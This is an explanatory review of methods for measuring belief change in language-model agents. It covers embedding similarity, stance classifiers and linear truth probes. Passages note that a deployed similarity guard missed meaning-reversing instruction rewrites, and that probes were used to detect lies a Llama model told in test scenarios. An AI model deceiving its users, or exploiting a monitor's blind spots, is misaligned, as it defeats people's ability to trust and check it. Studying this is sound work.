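Few users of embedding scores validate them thoroughly. In their paper on the Proxy Presumption, Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed measures of abstract social concepts. Eleven gave rigorous evidence that their measure was reliable, but only one gave rigorous evidence that it agreed with an independent measure of the same concept. None fully ruled out that its score reflected something else, such as topic or style. There is even less evidence on agents' beliefs, so most of the evidence below comes from other uses of similarity, such as search, paraphrase detection and checks on instructions.

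### Why opposite claims can have similar vectors

A simplified encoder might produce only three numbers, one for the text's stance on whether lightning can strike the same place twice and the other two for its topic and wording. Real encoders don't label their entries this way, but the example shows how cosine similarity behaves when stance is a small part of the vector.

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the first text |
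|---|---|---|
| "Lightning can strike the same place twice." | (1, 5, 0) | 1.00 |
| "Lightning cannot strike the same place twice." | (−1, 5, 0) | 0.92 |
| "A tower hit last year could well be hit again." | (1, 3, 4) | 0.62 |

All three vectors have length √26. The dot product of the first two is −1 + 25 + 0 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/26, or about 0.92. The dot product of the first and third is 1 + 15 + 0 = 16, so their similarity is 16/26, or about 0.62. A researcher who treats any similarity below 0.8 as a change of belief would miss the agent that reversed its view and flag the one that only reworded its view.

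The result depends on the stance entry being small. If the first two vectors were (5, 1, 0) and (−5, 1, 0), their similarity would be −0.92, and the reversal would be obvious. Researchers have to test the encoder to find out how much of a real embedding reflects stance.

### The Proxy Presumption

"Proxy Presumption" is the name that Li and colleagues give to the unchecked step from distance to concept. They write the general case of the example above as

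cos(e₁, e₂) = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²))

where c is the part of each embedding that carries the concept and z is everything else. When z is much larger than c, the score mostly reflects whether the two texts match in z.

They also argue that training on text alone cannot guarantee that an encoder separates c from z. Suppose that a process G generates each document from hidden factors h, two of which are stance and formality, and that these factors follow a bell-shaped distribution that looks the same from every direction. Rotating the factors to get h′ = Rh therefore leaves their distribution unchanged. Now define a second process G′ that undoes the rotation before generating the text. G′ produces the same documents from h′ as G does from h, so the documents fit both descriptions equally well. But the first factor in h′ might be an equal blend of stance and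 formality, so a high value could mean that the text strongly affirms the claim or only that it is formal.

This proof shows that success isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that any particular encoder fails. It assumes that the hidden factors are independent and that training uses only the text. Developers of current encoders also use labelled data, which can provide the missing information. Rotating the vectors also leaves their cosine similarity unchanged, because it preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Li and colleagues make a simpler point, which is therefore more damaging to a before-and-after comparison. Even a perfect encoder, which kept stance in separate entries from everything else, would give a misleading score if the researcher computed similarity over the whole vector.

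They give a small demonstration using comments that people had labelled for emotions. A gratitude score computed from embeddings matched the human labels well, and eight versions of it agreed closely. Yet a simple statistical summary of the comments' words predicted 78% of the variation in the score. This may be harmless for gratitude, because people usually express it with a few words such as "thanks". But word choice doesn't distinguish beliefs about lightning in the same way, because people on both sides of the dispute write about lightning, towers and strikes.

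### How current encoders handle negation

Cao tested whether encoders give enough weight to the word "not". In one example, people rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost identical in meaning to the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine encoders placed the headline closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. With BGE-large, a widely used encoder, similarity to the headline was 0.94 for the negation and 0.89 for the paraphrase.

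Across a large set of sentence pairs, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its negation than to its paraphrase in 52% of cases when people considered the paraphrase roughly equivalent. When people considered the paraphrase nearly identical in meaning, the encoders placed the sentence closer to the paraphrase in 77% of cases. Negating a sentence therefore shifts its embedding about as much as a moderate change in detail does. That may suit a search engine, since a page denying a claim is still relevant to it, but it makes embedding similarity a poor basis for deciding whether an agent now denies what it used to affirm.

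Encoders look better when the wording barely changes. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) uses pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, such as a change from 1,200 residents to 1,400. Banerjee and Usbeck paraphrased one sentence in each pair by translating it into German and back, then checked which of the two originals an encoder placed closer to the paraphrase. The encoder chose the contradicting sentence in only 1.2% of cases. However, the paraphrases had to keep every number and name, so the encoder could have succeeded by matching those words. Only 1% of the edits added or removed a negation, so the result provides almost no evidence about how encoders handle "not".

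### An audit that separates wording from meaning

Frias designed a test to find out whether similarity follows what a text says or how it says it. Each group of texts starts from one sentence, the anchor, and has four variants. Two of them agree with the anchor and two reverse it, and within each pair one shares many words with the anchor and the other shares few. Applied to the lightning claim, the design would look like this:

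| Compared with "Lightning can strike the same place twice" | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim | "Lightning can strike the same spot twice." | "A tower hit last year could well be hit again." |
| Opposite claim | "Lightning cannot strike the same place twice." | "Once a bolt has hit a tower, the danger there is over." |

The design is needed because people don't write all four kinds equally often. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes changing only a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of its words. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. A test set made only of natural reversals and full restatements therefore compares the bottom-left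 cell of the table with the top-right one, and can't separate the effect of meaning from the effect of wording.

The study used one task about whether two hypotheses were the same and another about whether a rewrite preserved a constraint. Each task had ten anchors, for 80 pairs in total. Frias scored the pairs with nine encoder configurations, built from seven underlying encoders, and summarised the results as AUROC, the probability that a random agreeing pair gets a higher similarity than a random disagreeing pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

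When Frias imitated the obvious kind of test set, AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the rest. Reversals almost always scored as more similar to the original than faithful restatements did. With word overlap held constant, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815. The typical configuration scored about 0.73, well above chance, but the one used in the deployed guard scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other. All nine configurations separated high word overlap from low almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.975, so similarity reliably measured wording but only sometimes measured meaning.

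The strongest encoders did better still at distinguishing a complete reversal from a paraphrase with the same word overlap, the comparison that matters most for a guard. The two best, BGE and mxbai, both scored 0.90 on the first task, and 0.79 and 0.82 respectively on the second. Their embeddings contain information about whether two texts agree, but a single similarity cut-off doesn't extract it reliably. The best cut-off for pairs with many shared words differed by 0.11 to 0.56 from the best one for pairs with few, and a tool can't determine which kind of pair it has from the similarity score alone.

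Frias then tested the deployed guard on 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning, and it caught none of them. The guard was set to flag only scores below 0.60, and the lowest score among the 56 was 0.83. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants who report chest tightness, and scored 0.96. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. A stricter cut-off would barely have helped. Even when Frias tuned the cut-off on the test data, the guard's average accuracy across harmful and faithful rewrites stayed below 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

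Embedding similarity did worse on rewrites that weakened "must" to "should" than on negations. Its AUROC was about 0.44 for negations, but for the weakened rewrites it was 0.000 on one set and 0.125 on the other, so they nearly always scored as more faithful than the faithful ones. This is a problem for measuring degrees of belief, because an agent can lower its stated confidence by changing one word, as in going from "lightning can certainly strike twice" to "lightning can probably strike twice".

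The study is small, with ten pairs per cell, and most of the separate estimates for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs are individually consistent with chance. One language model generated the pairs, all short software or clinical instructions, and one person labelled them. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The exact figures may not carry over to paragraphs written by an agent, which contain more sentences in which a change of view could show. The confusion between wording and meaning probably will, because it comes from how people reverse and restate claims. Frias twice accepted a result that this confusion had produced. In one of them, reversing a sentence moved its embedding less than restating it in all 180 comparisons. Once word overlap was equal, reversing it moved the embedding more in 29 of 36.

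### Attempts at repair

One approach is to subtract whatever the texts have in common. Li and colleagues propose "counterfactual neutralization", in which a language model rewrites the text to remove its stance while keeping its topic and style. The researcher scores both versions against a reference text and takes the difference:

adjusted score = score of the original − score of the neutral version

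In the three-number example, this works as long as the rewrite sets the stance entry to 0 and changes nothing else. With (1, 5, 0) as the reference, texts that affirm the claim get small positive scores and texts that deny it get small negative ones, however they word it. Li and colleagues haven't tested the full method on new data, and a real rewrite will also change some of the wording. The method may also be unnecessary here, because a language model has to recognise a text's stance to remove it, so the researcher could ask that model what the stance is.

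The pro-minus-anti score that Probine and colleagues use similarly requires two reference texts that differ only in stance. With (1, 5, 0) as the pro text and (−1, 5, 0) as the anti text, every text in the earlier table gets the right sign. Both (1, 5, 0) and (1, 3, 4) score 0.08, and (−1, 5, 0) scores −0.08. But suppose the anti text is written in a different style and has the vector (−1, 3, 4). The denial (−1, 5, 0) then has a similarity of 0.92 to the pro text and 0.62 to the anti text. Its score is 0.31, which wrongly indicates support, because it is worded like the pro text. A researcher can reduce this risk by writing many matched pairs of reference texts that differ in as few words as possible.

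Another option is to replace the encoder with a contradiction classifier, a model that reads both texts together and classifies one as following from the other, contradicting it, or neither. This avoids reducing each text to a separate vector before comparing them. In Frias's tests, one such classifier had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set of rewrites but only 0.533 on a set from a separate writing session. A rule that combined similarity with word overlap fell similarly, from 0.750 to 0.533, although Frias had predicted it would pass. Faithful rewrites in the second set varied much more in how many words they kept, so the relationship the rule had learned no longer held. The second set had only 40 items and the classifier's confidence interval was wide, so these results aren't evidence against contradiction classifiers in general, but they do show that a repair needs testing on texts from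 a different source.

Researchers can also adjust embeddings to better separate opposing claims. Cao gives more weight to the embedding entries that best distinguish negations from paraphrases in a set of examples, without changing the encoder. This improved performance on both simple and complex negation tasks, and researchers can drop the weights when topic matters more. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instead retrained encoders to find arguments for or against a given claim. Before retraining, 39.7% of the arguments their best encoder returned were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Retraining reduced this to 2%.

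The improvement had a drawback that Sparacino and colleagues call "topical collapse". The encoder began to rely on words such as "supports" and "refutes", and on another dataset the share of arguments that took the requested side on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. In a belief-change experiment, an encoder with this fault might place a denial about lightning close to a denial about vaccines. More varied training examples reduced the problem for the largest encoder, but a smaller one then made more errors about stance. These results show that an encoder can give stance a much larger share of the vector, but a researcher would still have to check this for the claims in her own study.

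Contradictory examples also need careful construction. Banerjee and Usbeck found that in older benchmarks, trained systems could often identify a contradiction from its style, without using the statement it was supposed to contradict. Their method uses cosine similarity to find related passages and a separate score to detect disagreement. On the Wikipedia benchmark, which removes these stylistic cues, it ranked the contradicting sentence above the agreeing one 39.9% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the best earlier method. The disagreement score mainly detected numbers, regardless of their size, so it rated 1,250 and 9,000 as equally inconsistent with "about 1,200".

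The most direct solution is a stance classifier, which reads one text and labels it as for, against or unclear. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used language models for this, after checking them against human labels on Reddit discussions. Accuracy ranged from 0.81 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.96 for GPT-5 mini. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.70 to 0.94. They then simulated a discussion of capitalism among 200 human-like agents. When they added 80 agents that argued against capitalism, 35.2% of the original 200 were classified as opposed to it at the end, compared with 2.0% without the added agents.

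There is much better reason to trust a classifier as a measure of stance when it has been checked against human readers than to trust an untested embedding distance. But He and colleagues checked the classifier on posts written by people, and it might make different mistakes on text written by agents. A researcher could have people label a sample of her own agents' texts from before and after the intervention, since an error that became more common afterwards would look like a change of stance.

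Even a perfect stance classifier identifies only the position a text expresses. The agents in this simulation were instructed to adopt the views of particular Reddit users, so a classifier that labels their posts correctly may be measuring how well they play a role. The same limit applies to studies that avoid free text, such as *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), in which agents with assigned personas filled in a six-item rating scale.

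### What similarity can still show

Similarity works well for questions about topic, style and repetition. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) used it to compare simulated group chats with real ones. Consecutive messages were more alike in the simulated chats, both between agents and within one agent's turns, which is good evidence that the simulations were more repetitive than human conversation. Li, Li and Zhou likewise found that the average embedding of Moltbook posts stabilised within days, while individual posts stayed varied. That finding is about what the agents wrote about, so it doesn't depend on whether the encoder detects negation.

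In the lightning experiment, similarity is most useful alongside a stance classifier. If the stance flips while similarity stays at 0.95, the agent has reversed its claim with little change of wording. If similarity falls to 0.6 and the stance stays the same, the agent has probably reworded its claim or moved to a different aspect of the topic. The researcher should also have the agent write about the claim twice with no dispute in between, to measure how much similarity varies anyway. She can then start with the transcripts where similarity drops unusually far, but a small drop is no reason to skip a transcript.

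## How linear probes read a model's activations

With a linear probe, the researcher chooses the statement to score. In the lightning experiment, she can use the same sentence before and after the dispute, so the agent's wording can't affect which sentence she scores. The surrounding conversation still changes, and the probe's score also depends on how she built the probe.

### Building a truth probe

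A researcher building a linear probe starts with statements whose truth or falsity is undisputed. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote thousands of them for Meta's LLaMA-2 models, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false) and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" (true). They kept the statements simple so that the models would almost certainly have learned whether they were true. They also collected text that was neither true nor false but ended in a likely or an unlikely word, because a probe meant to detect truth could easily detect probable text instead. In a negated sentence, the probable word can make the statement false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest LLaMA-2 model rated "France" the most probable country.

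Next, the researcher runs each statement through the model and saves one activation, usually from the last token at a middle layer. Only that token's activation can reflect the whole statement, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Marks and Tegmark tested this location by running the model on two prompts, one that ended by asking whether Toronto is in Canada and another that asked the same about Chicago. They then copied activations one at a time from the first run into the second. Copying the activation at the end of the statement, in the early and middle layers, moved the model's answer substantially from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

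She then fits a classifier to most of the statements and tests it on the rest. A harder test uses topics the classifier has never seen. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on statements whose truth and probability diverge, so the models' activations carry information about truth beyond how plausible the text is. However, probes trained on one task often fail on another. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions learned from different tasks were nearly at right angles, which would explain these failures.

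### Two ways to find the direction

Most researchers use logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical version. They subtract the average training activation μ from each activation h and compute

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any score into a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vector w to make p high for true statements and low for false ones, and the final w is the truth direction.

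Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(true) = σ(θ · (h − μ))

When the new statements are of the same kind as the training statements, the probe includes a correction, Σ⁻¹, which gives p(true) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)). The matrix Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same truth value, so the correction gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot.

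Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and a researcher trains probes on two true statements, at (5, 2) and (1, −2), and two false ones, at (−2, −1) and (−4, 1). The true statements average (3, 0) and the false ones (−3, 0), so θ = (6, 0). The overall average is (0, 0), so there is nothing to subtract. The two true statements differ because one is worded formally and the other informally, and formality shifts both numbers equally. Here Σ has 2.5 on its diagonal and 1.5 elsewhere, so Σ⁻¹θ = (3.75, −2.25). Logistic regression, if nothing limits the length of w, moves towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The closest opposing points are (1, −2) and (−2, −1), so the direction of w approaches that of their difference, (3, −1).

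| Statement | Activation | Mass-mean score | Corrected score | Logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (5, 2) | 30 | 14.25 | 13 |
| True, informal | (1, −2) | 6 | 8.25 | 5 |
| False | (−2, −1) | −12 | −5.25 | −5 |
| False | (−4, 1) | −24 | −17.25 | −13 |
| New: true, very informal | (−1, −4) | −6 | 5.25 | 1 |

A positive score means "true". All three probes classify the training statements correctly, but the plain mass-mean probe gets the new one wrong because it doesn't correct for formality. Its direction, (6, 0), still has the advantage of being exactly the average difference between true and false statements, while the other two directions are tilted to cancel out formality.

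The example also shows why a probe's output isn't necessarily a degree of confidence. The informal true statement has a mass-mean score of 6, and σ(6) is 0.998. Dividing θ by 6 would reduce the score to 1 and σ's output to 0.73, but every classification would stay the same.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels limit a researcher to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a probe to minimise this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

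loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the probe for giving 0.5 to everything. A pair scored 0.9 for yes and 0.2 for no has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair scored 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25. The probe's answer is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is 0.85 for the first pair.

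Swapping all the answers leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored better on the test questions. Across five models, the method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after adjusting for any bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

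A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss isn't specific to truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every pair, even though the probe ignores the answer. The proof doesn't show which feature training will find in practice, so they tested this with film reviews. They added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

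Levinstein and Herrmann, the two philosophers who proposed the four criteria, found a similar result in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), using plain statements and their negations. Their probes reached a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and most had learned to detect whether a statement was negated. They also point out that the second term of the loss rewards extreme answers. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, even when the model is uncertain. The recent studies below all train their probes on labels.

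### Choices that change a reading

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) is a good example of current practice. They trained logistic probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and chose layers by training on all but one of their datasets and testing on the one left out. With the probes, they then scored claims that a historical figure would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief in an ether that carries light, while the model played that person.

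A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones (AUROC near 0). The early layers mostly encoded a mixture of truth and grammar that reverses when a sentence contains "not". By the middle layers, a direction that separates true from false in both kinds of sentence had become stronger. Probes for arithmetic became accurate only in later layers, so the best layer for facts may be a poor one for calculations.

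Marks and Tegmark probed activations at the full stop rather than the last word, because activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as all those ending in "China", whether or not they were true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question using any fixed position. Activations may encode that a statement is true as soon as the model reaches the decisive word, but that information may not persist to the end. Their probe examines every token and learns which ones are informative.

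The text around a statement can change the truth direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones. An agent in a dispute about lightning is under constant pressure to evaluate the claim, so a probe trained on bare statements may not suit it. In a chat, the researcher must also decide whether the statement appears as the user's words or the model's own. Sturgeon and colleagues adapted tests from Slocum and colleagues but moved the statement from the assistant's turn to the user's. The switch made little difference to their results, but it might matter for an agent that has spent forty turns defending a position in its own voice.

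**Zero point.** Chat formatting can raise or lower every score at once. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescale scores so that false reference statements average 0 and true ones average 1:

calibrated score = (score − false average) / (true average − false average)

In the two-number example, the mass-mean averages are −18 and 18, so the false statement that scored −12 has a calibrated score of 6/36, or 0.17. If a new chat format added 15 to every score, that statement would score 3 and seem true. The averages would also rise by 15, to −3 and 33, so the calibrated score would still be 0.17. In a belief-change experiment, this calibration works only if the intervention doesn't affect the reference statements.

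Fine-tuning can rotate a model's truth direction. Sturgeon and colleagues compared probes from before and after a type of training that makes a model broadly harmful, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. They therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. This keeps the probe accurate, but a shift in its readings could then come from the change of probe rather than from the model. When they scored the harmful models with the original probes, the shifts were as large or larger, so the new probes hadn't caused them.

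### True, false or neither

A probe with two answers has to place every statement somewhere between true and false. A score in the middle might mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe can't separate the classes well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third class, "neither", and trained it on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They fit one probe to separate true statements from the rest, another for false statements and another for "neither". A final step converts the three scores z into probabilities:

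p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)]

Across 16 models, two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even when the probes could abstain. The three-way probe did much better. It also produced directions for "true" and "false" that were not exact opposites, although they would be if truth were represented by a single direction.

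In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) interpret the three classes as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. They calibrate the probabilities on a separate set of statements and pick the layer where those probabilities best fit the labels. They caution that calibration doesn't make the probabilities the model's credences. It matches them to the labels, so that about 80% of the statements given a probability of 0.8 are true.

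A third class, "neither", would be useful in the lightning experiment because an agent might give up its view without adopting the opposite one. But the training examples for this class are about cities and drugs that don't exist, whereas lightning is familiar to the agent. Doubt caused by good arguments on both sides may produce quite different activations from those produced by an unfamiliar name.

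### Control tasks

A classifier with thousands of inputs can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

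selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, since the network could learn almost any labelling. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On ELMo's second layer, a linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4).

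A researcher could test whether a truth probe can recognise individual cities by giving each city a random label and applying it to every statement about that city. If the probe learns these labels, some of its success on the real task may come from remembering cities. Dies and colleagues guard against this by never using the same city, drug or word in both training and test statements.

Random labels used as a control should preserve whatever shortcut the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early activations worked more often, so the probes could have used position as a shortcut. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels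 still had a higher AUROC, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they had learned more than position.

Control tasks have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper casts doubt on whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone. Even a highly selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't use them when he buys shares.

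### Steering

Researchers can test for use by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the model's activations and letting the computation continue. Marks and Tegmark showed models a Spanish word with a translation and asked whether the statement was true. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then measured how much of the gap between false and true statements this closed:

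effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

D is the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE". If D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises it to 0.4 for the false ones, the effect is the rise of 1.2 divided by the gap of 1.6, or 0.75.

With probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the mass-mean direction had an effect of 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression. Yet the two kinds of probe classified the translations with about equal accuracy. This fits the two-number example, in which the direction that best separates the classes isn't the direction in which they differ. But the mass-mean direction from likely and unlikely text also had an effect of 0.70, even though it classified true statements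 poorly. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain this result, which shows that a researcher can change a model's verdicts with a direction that isn't a good measure of truth.

Steering can also change the output in ways that have nothing to do with truth, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a control. They stop a sentence just before the decisive word, as in "The city of Riga is in", and push the activation towards "true" and, separately, away from it. Each time, they record the change in the log-probability of "Latvia" and of random text of the same length:

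specific effect = (change for "Latvia" − change for random text, pushing towards "true") − (the same difference, pushing away)

If a push towards "true" raises "Latvia" by 1.0 and the random text by 0.8, and a push away lowers both by 0.6, the specific effect is only 0.2. Most of the apparent effect on truth is a general disturbance. On a standardised scale, their three-way probe's "true" direction had a specific effect of 0.44. The mass-mean direction, which had done best in Marks and Tegmark's test, had the weakest specific effect of the four directions they compared, at 0.16. The two tests intervene in different places and define success differently, so a direction that changes whether a model labels a finished sentence true or false may have little effect on which fact the model generates.

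## Whether a truth probe detects belief

A probe can fail to measure what a model believes even if it sorts true statements from false ones and adding its direction to the activations changes the model's answers. Researchers can check for this problem by testing the probe on new kinds of sentence, in new contexts, and on false statements that have a feature usually found in true ones, or true statements that lack it.

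### Accurate until someone adds "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann ran an early test of this kind. They rebuilt a method from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes, to classify statements about topics such as animals, companies and scientific facts. Levinstein and Herrmann used activations from three late layers of a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They trained the networks on all topics but one and tested them on the remaining topic. Then they negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across the three layers.

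| Test topic | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score around 50%. An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, which means the probes had found something related to truth that often reverses when a sentence contains "not". For the last column, the training data included the original version of every test statement, plus labelled negations from the other topic, but accuracy on negations was still well below accuracy on the originals.

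This result is strong evidence against those probes but weaker evidence against linear probes in general. A flexible classifier can fit quirks of its training data more easily than a linear probe can, and later work suggests that the last few layers are not the best ones to probe.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negations in the training data would probably fix this fault. They doubt that more data can fix the general problem, which is that a probe may learn a property that coincides with truth in its training data. Similarly, a classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. Truth probes are especially prone to this because researchers have to train them on statements whose labels nobody would dispute, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage.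 On the remaining statements, truth coincides with other properties the probe could be detecting. Levinstein and Herrmann's list of these includes being commonly believed and being easy to check online.

Labelling errors make this problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which is a popular simplification. On a mislabelled item like this, a probe that tracks common belief scores better than one that tracks truth.

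The difference would matter in the lightning experiment, because "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is a common saying but false. A probe that tracked what people commonly say might classify it as true before the dispute started, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the agent had always believed it. She could not have discovered this problem from a training set about the locations of cities.

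As with contrast-consistent search, coherent readings don't settle the matter. If C is the property of being commonly believed, then for any claim x,

Pr(x and C) + Pr(not x, or not C) = 1

A probe could therefore give a statement and its negation readings that add up to 1 while measuring "true and commonly believed".

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), proposed an explanation for the negation failure. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane spanned by two directions. A general truth direction, t_G, separates them whatever the grammar. A polarity-dependent direction, t_P, also separates them, but it points the other way when the sentence contains a negation. In their model an activation is approximately

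activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is an average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is (0, 0), t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements then has the direction (2, 4), and one trained on both affirmative and negated statements has the direction (2, 0).

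| Statement | Activation | Affirmative-only probe | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lightning can strike the same place twice" (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| "Lightning strikes only at night" (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| "Lightning does not strike only at night" (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| "Lightning cannot strike the same place twice" (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The affirmative-only probe misclassifies both negated statements because t_P is longer than t_G and outweighs it in the score. It would classify the denial in the last row as true even if the agent's belief had never changed. In the probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements, the contributions of t_P cancel.

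Bürger and colleagues found this structure in several Llama and Gemma models and built a classifier based on it. The classifier was 95% accurate on lies that a Llama 3 model told in 52 short scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

Poulis and colleagues later measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains at each layer of a Llama model. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and after that t_G explained more. The plane therefore seems to be an intermediate stage in the computation. A linear probe that reads a suitable middle layer and has negations in its training data can avoid the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found. But this rules out only one of the rival properties they list, "true and contains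 no negation".

### Tests of the four criteria

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that truth directions stay consistent across logical changes, such as negation, only in more capable models. It also cautions that the probes may not measure truth.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on the output of single attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed what the models did next, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity depended on the training data, and probes trained on diverse examples found directions that worked across domains. Single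 heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

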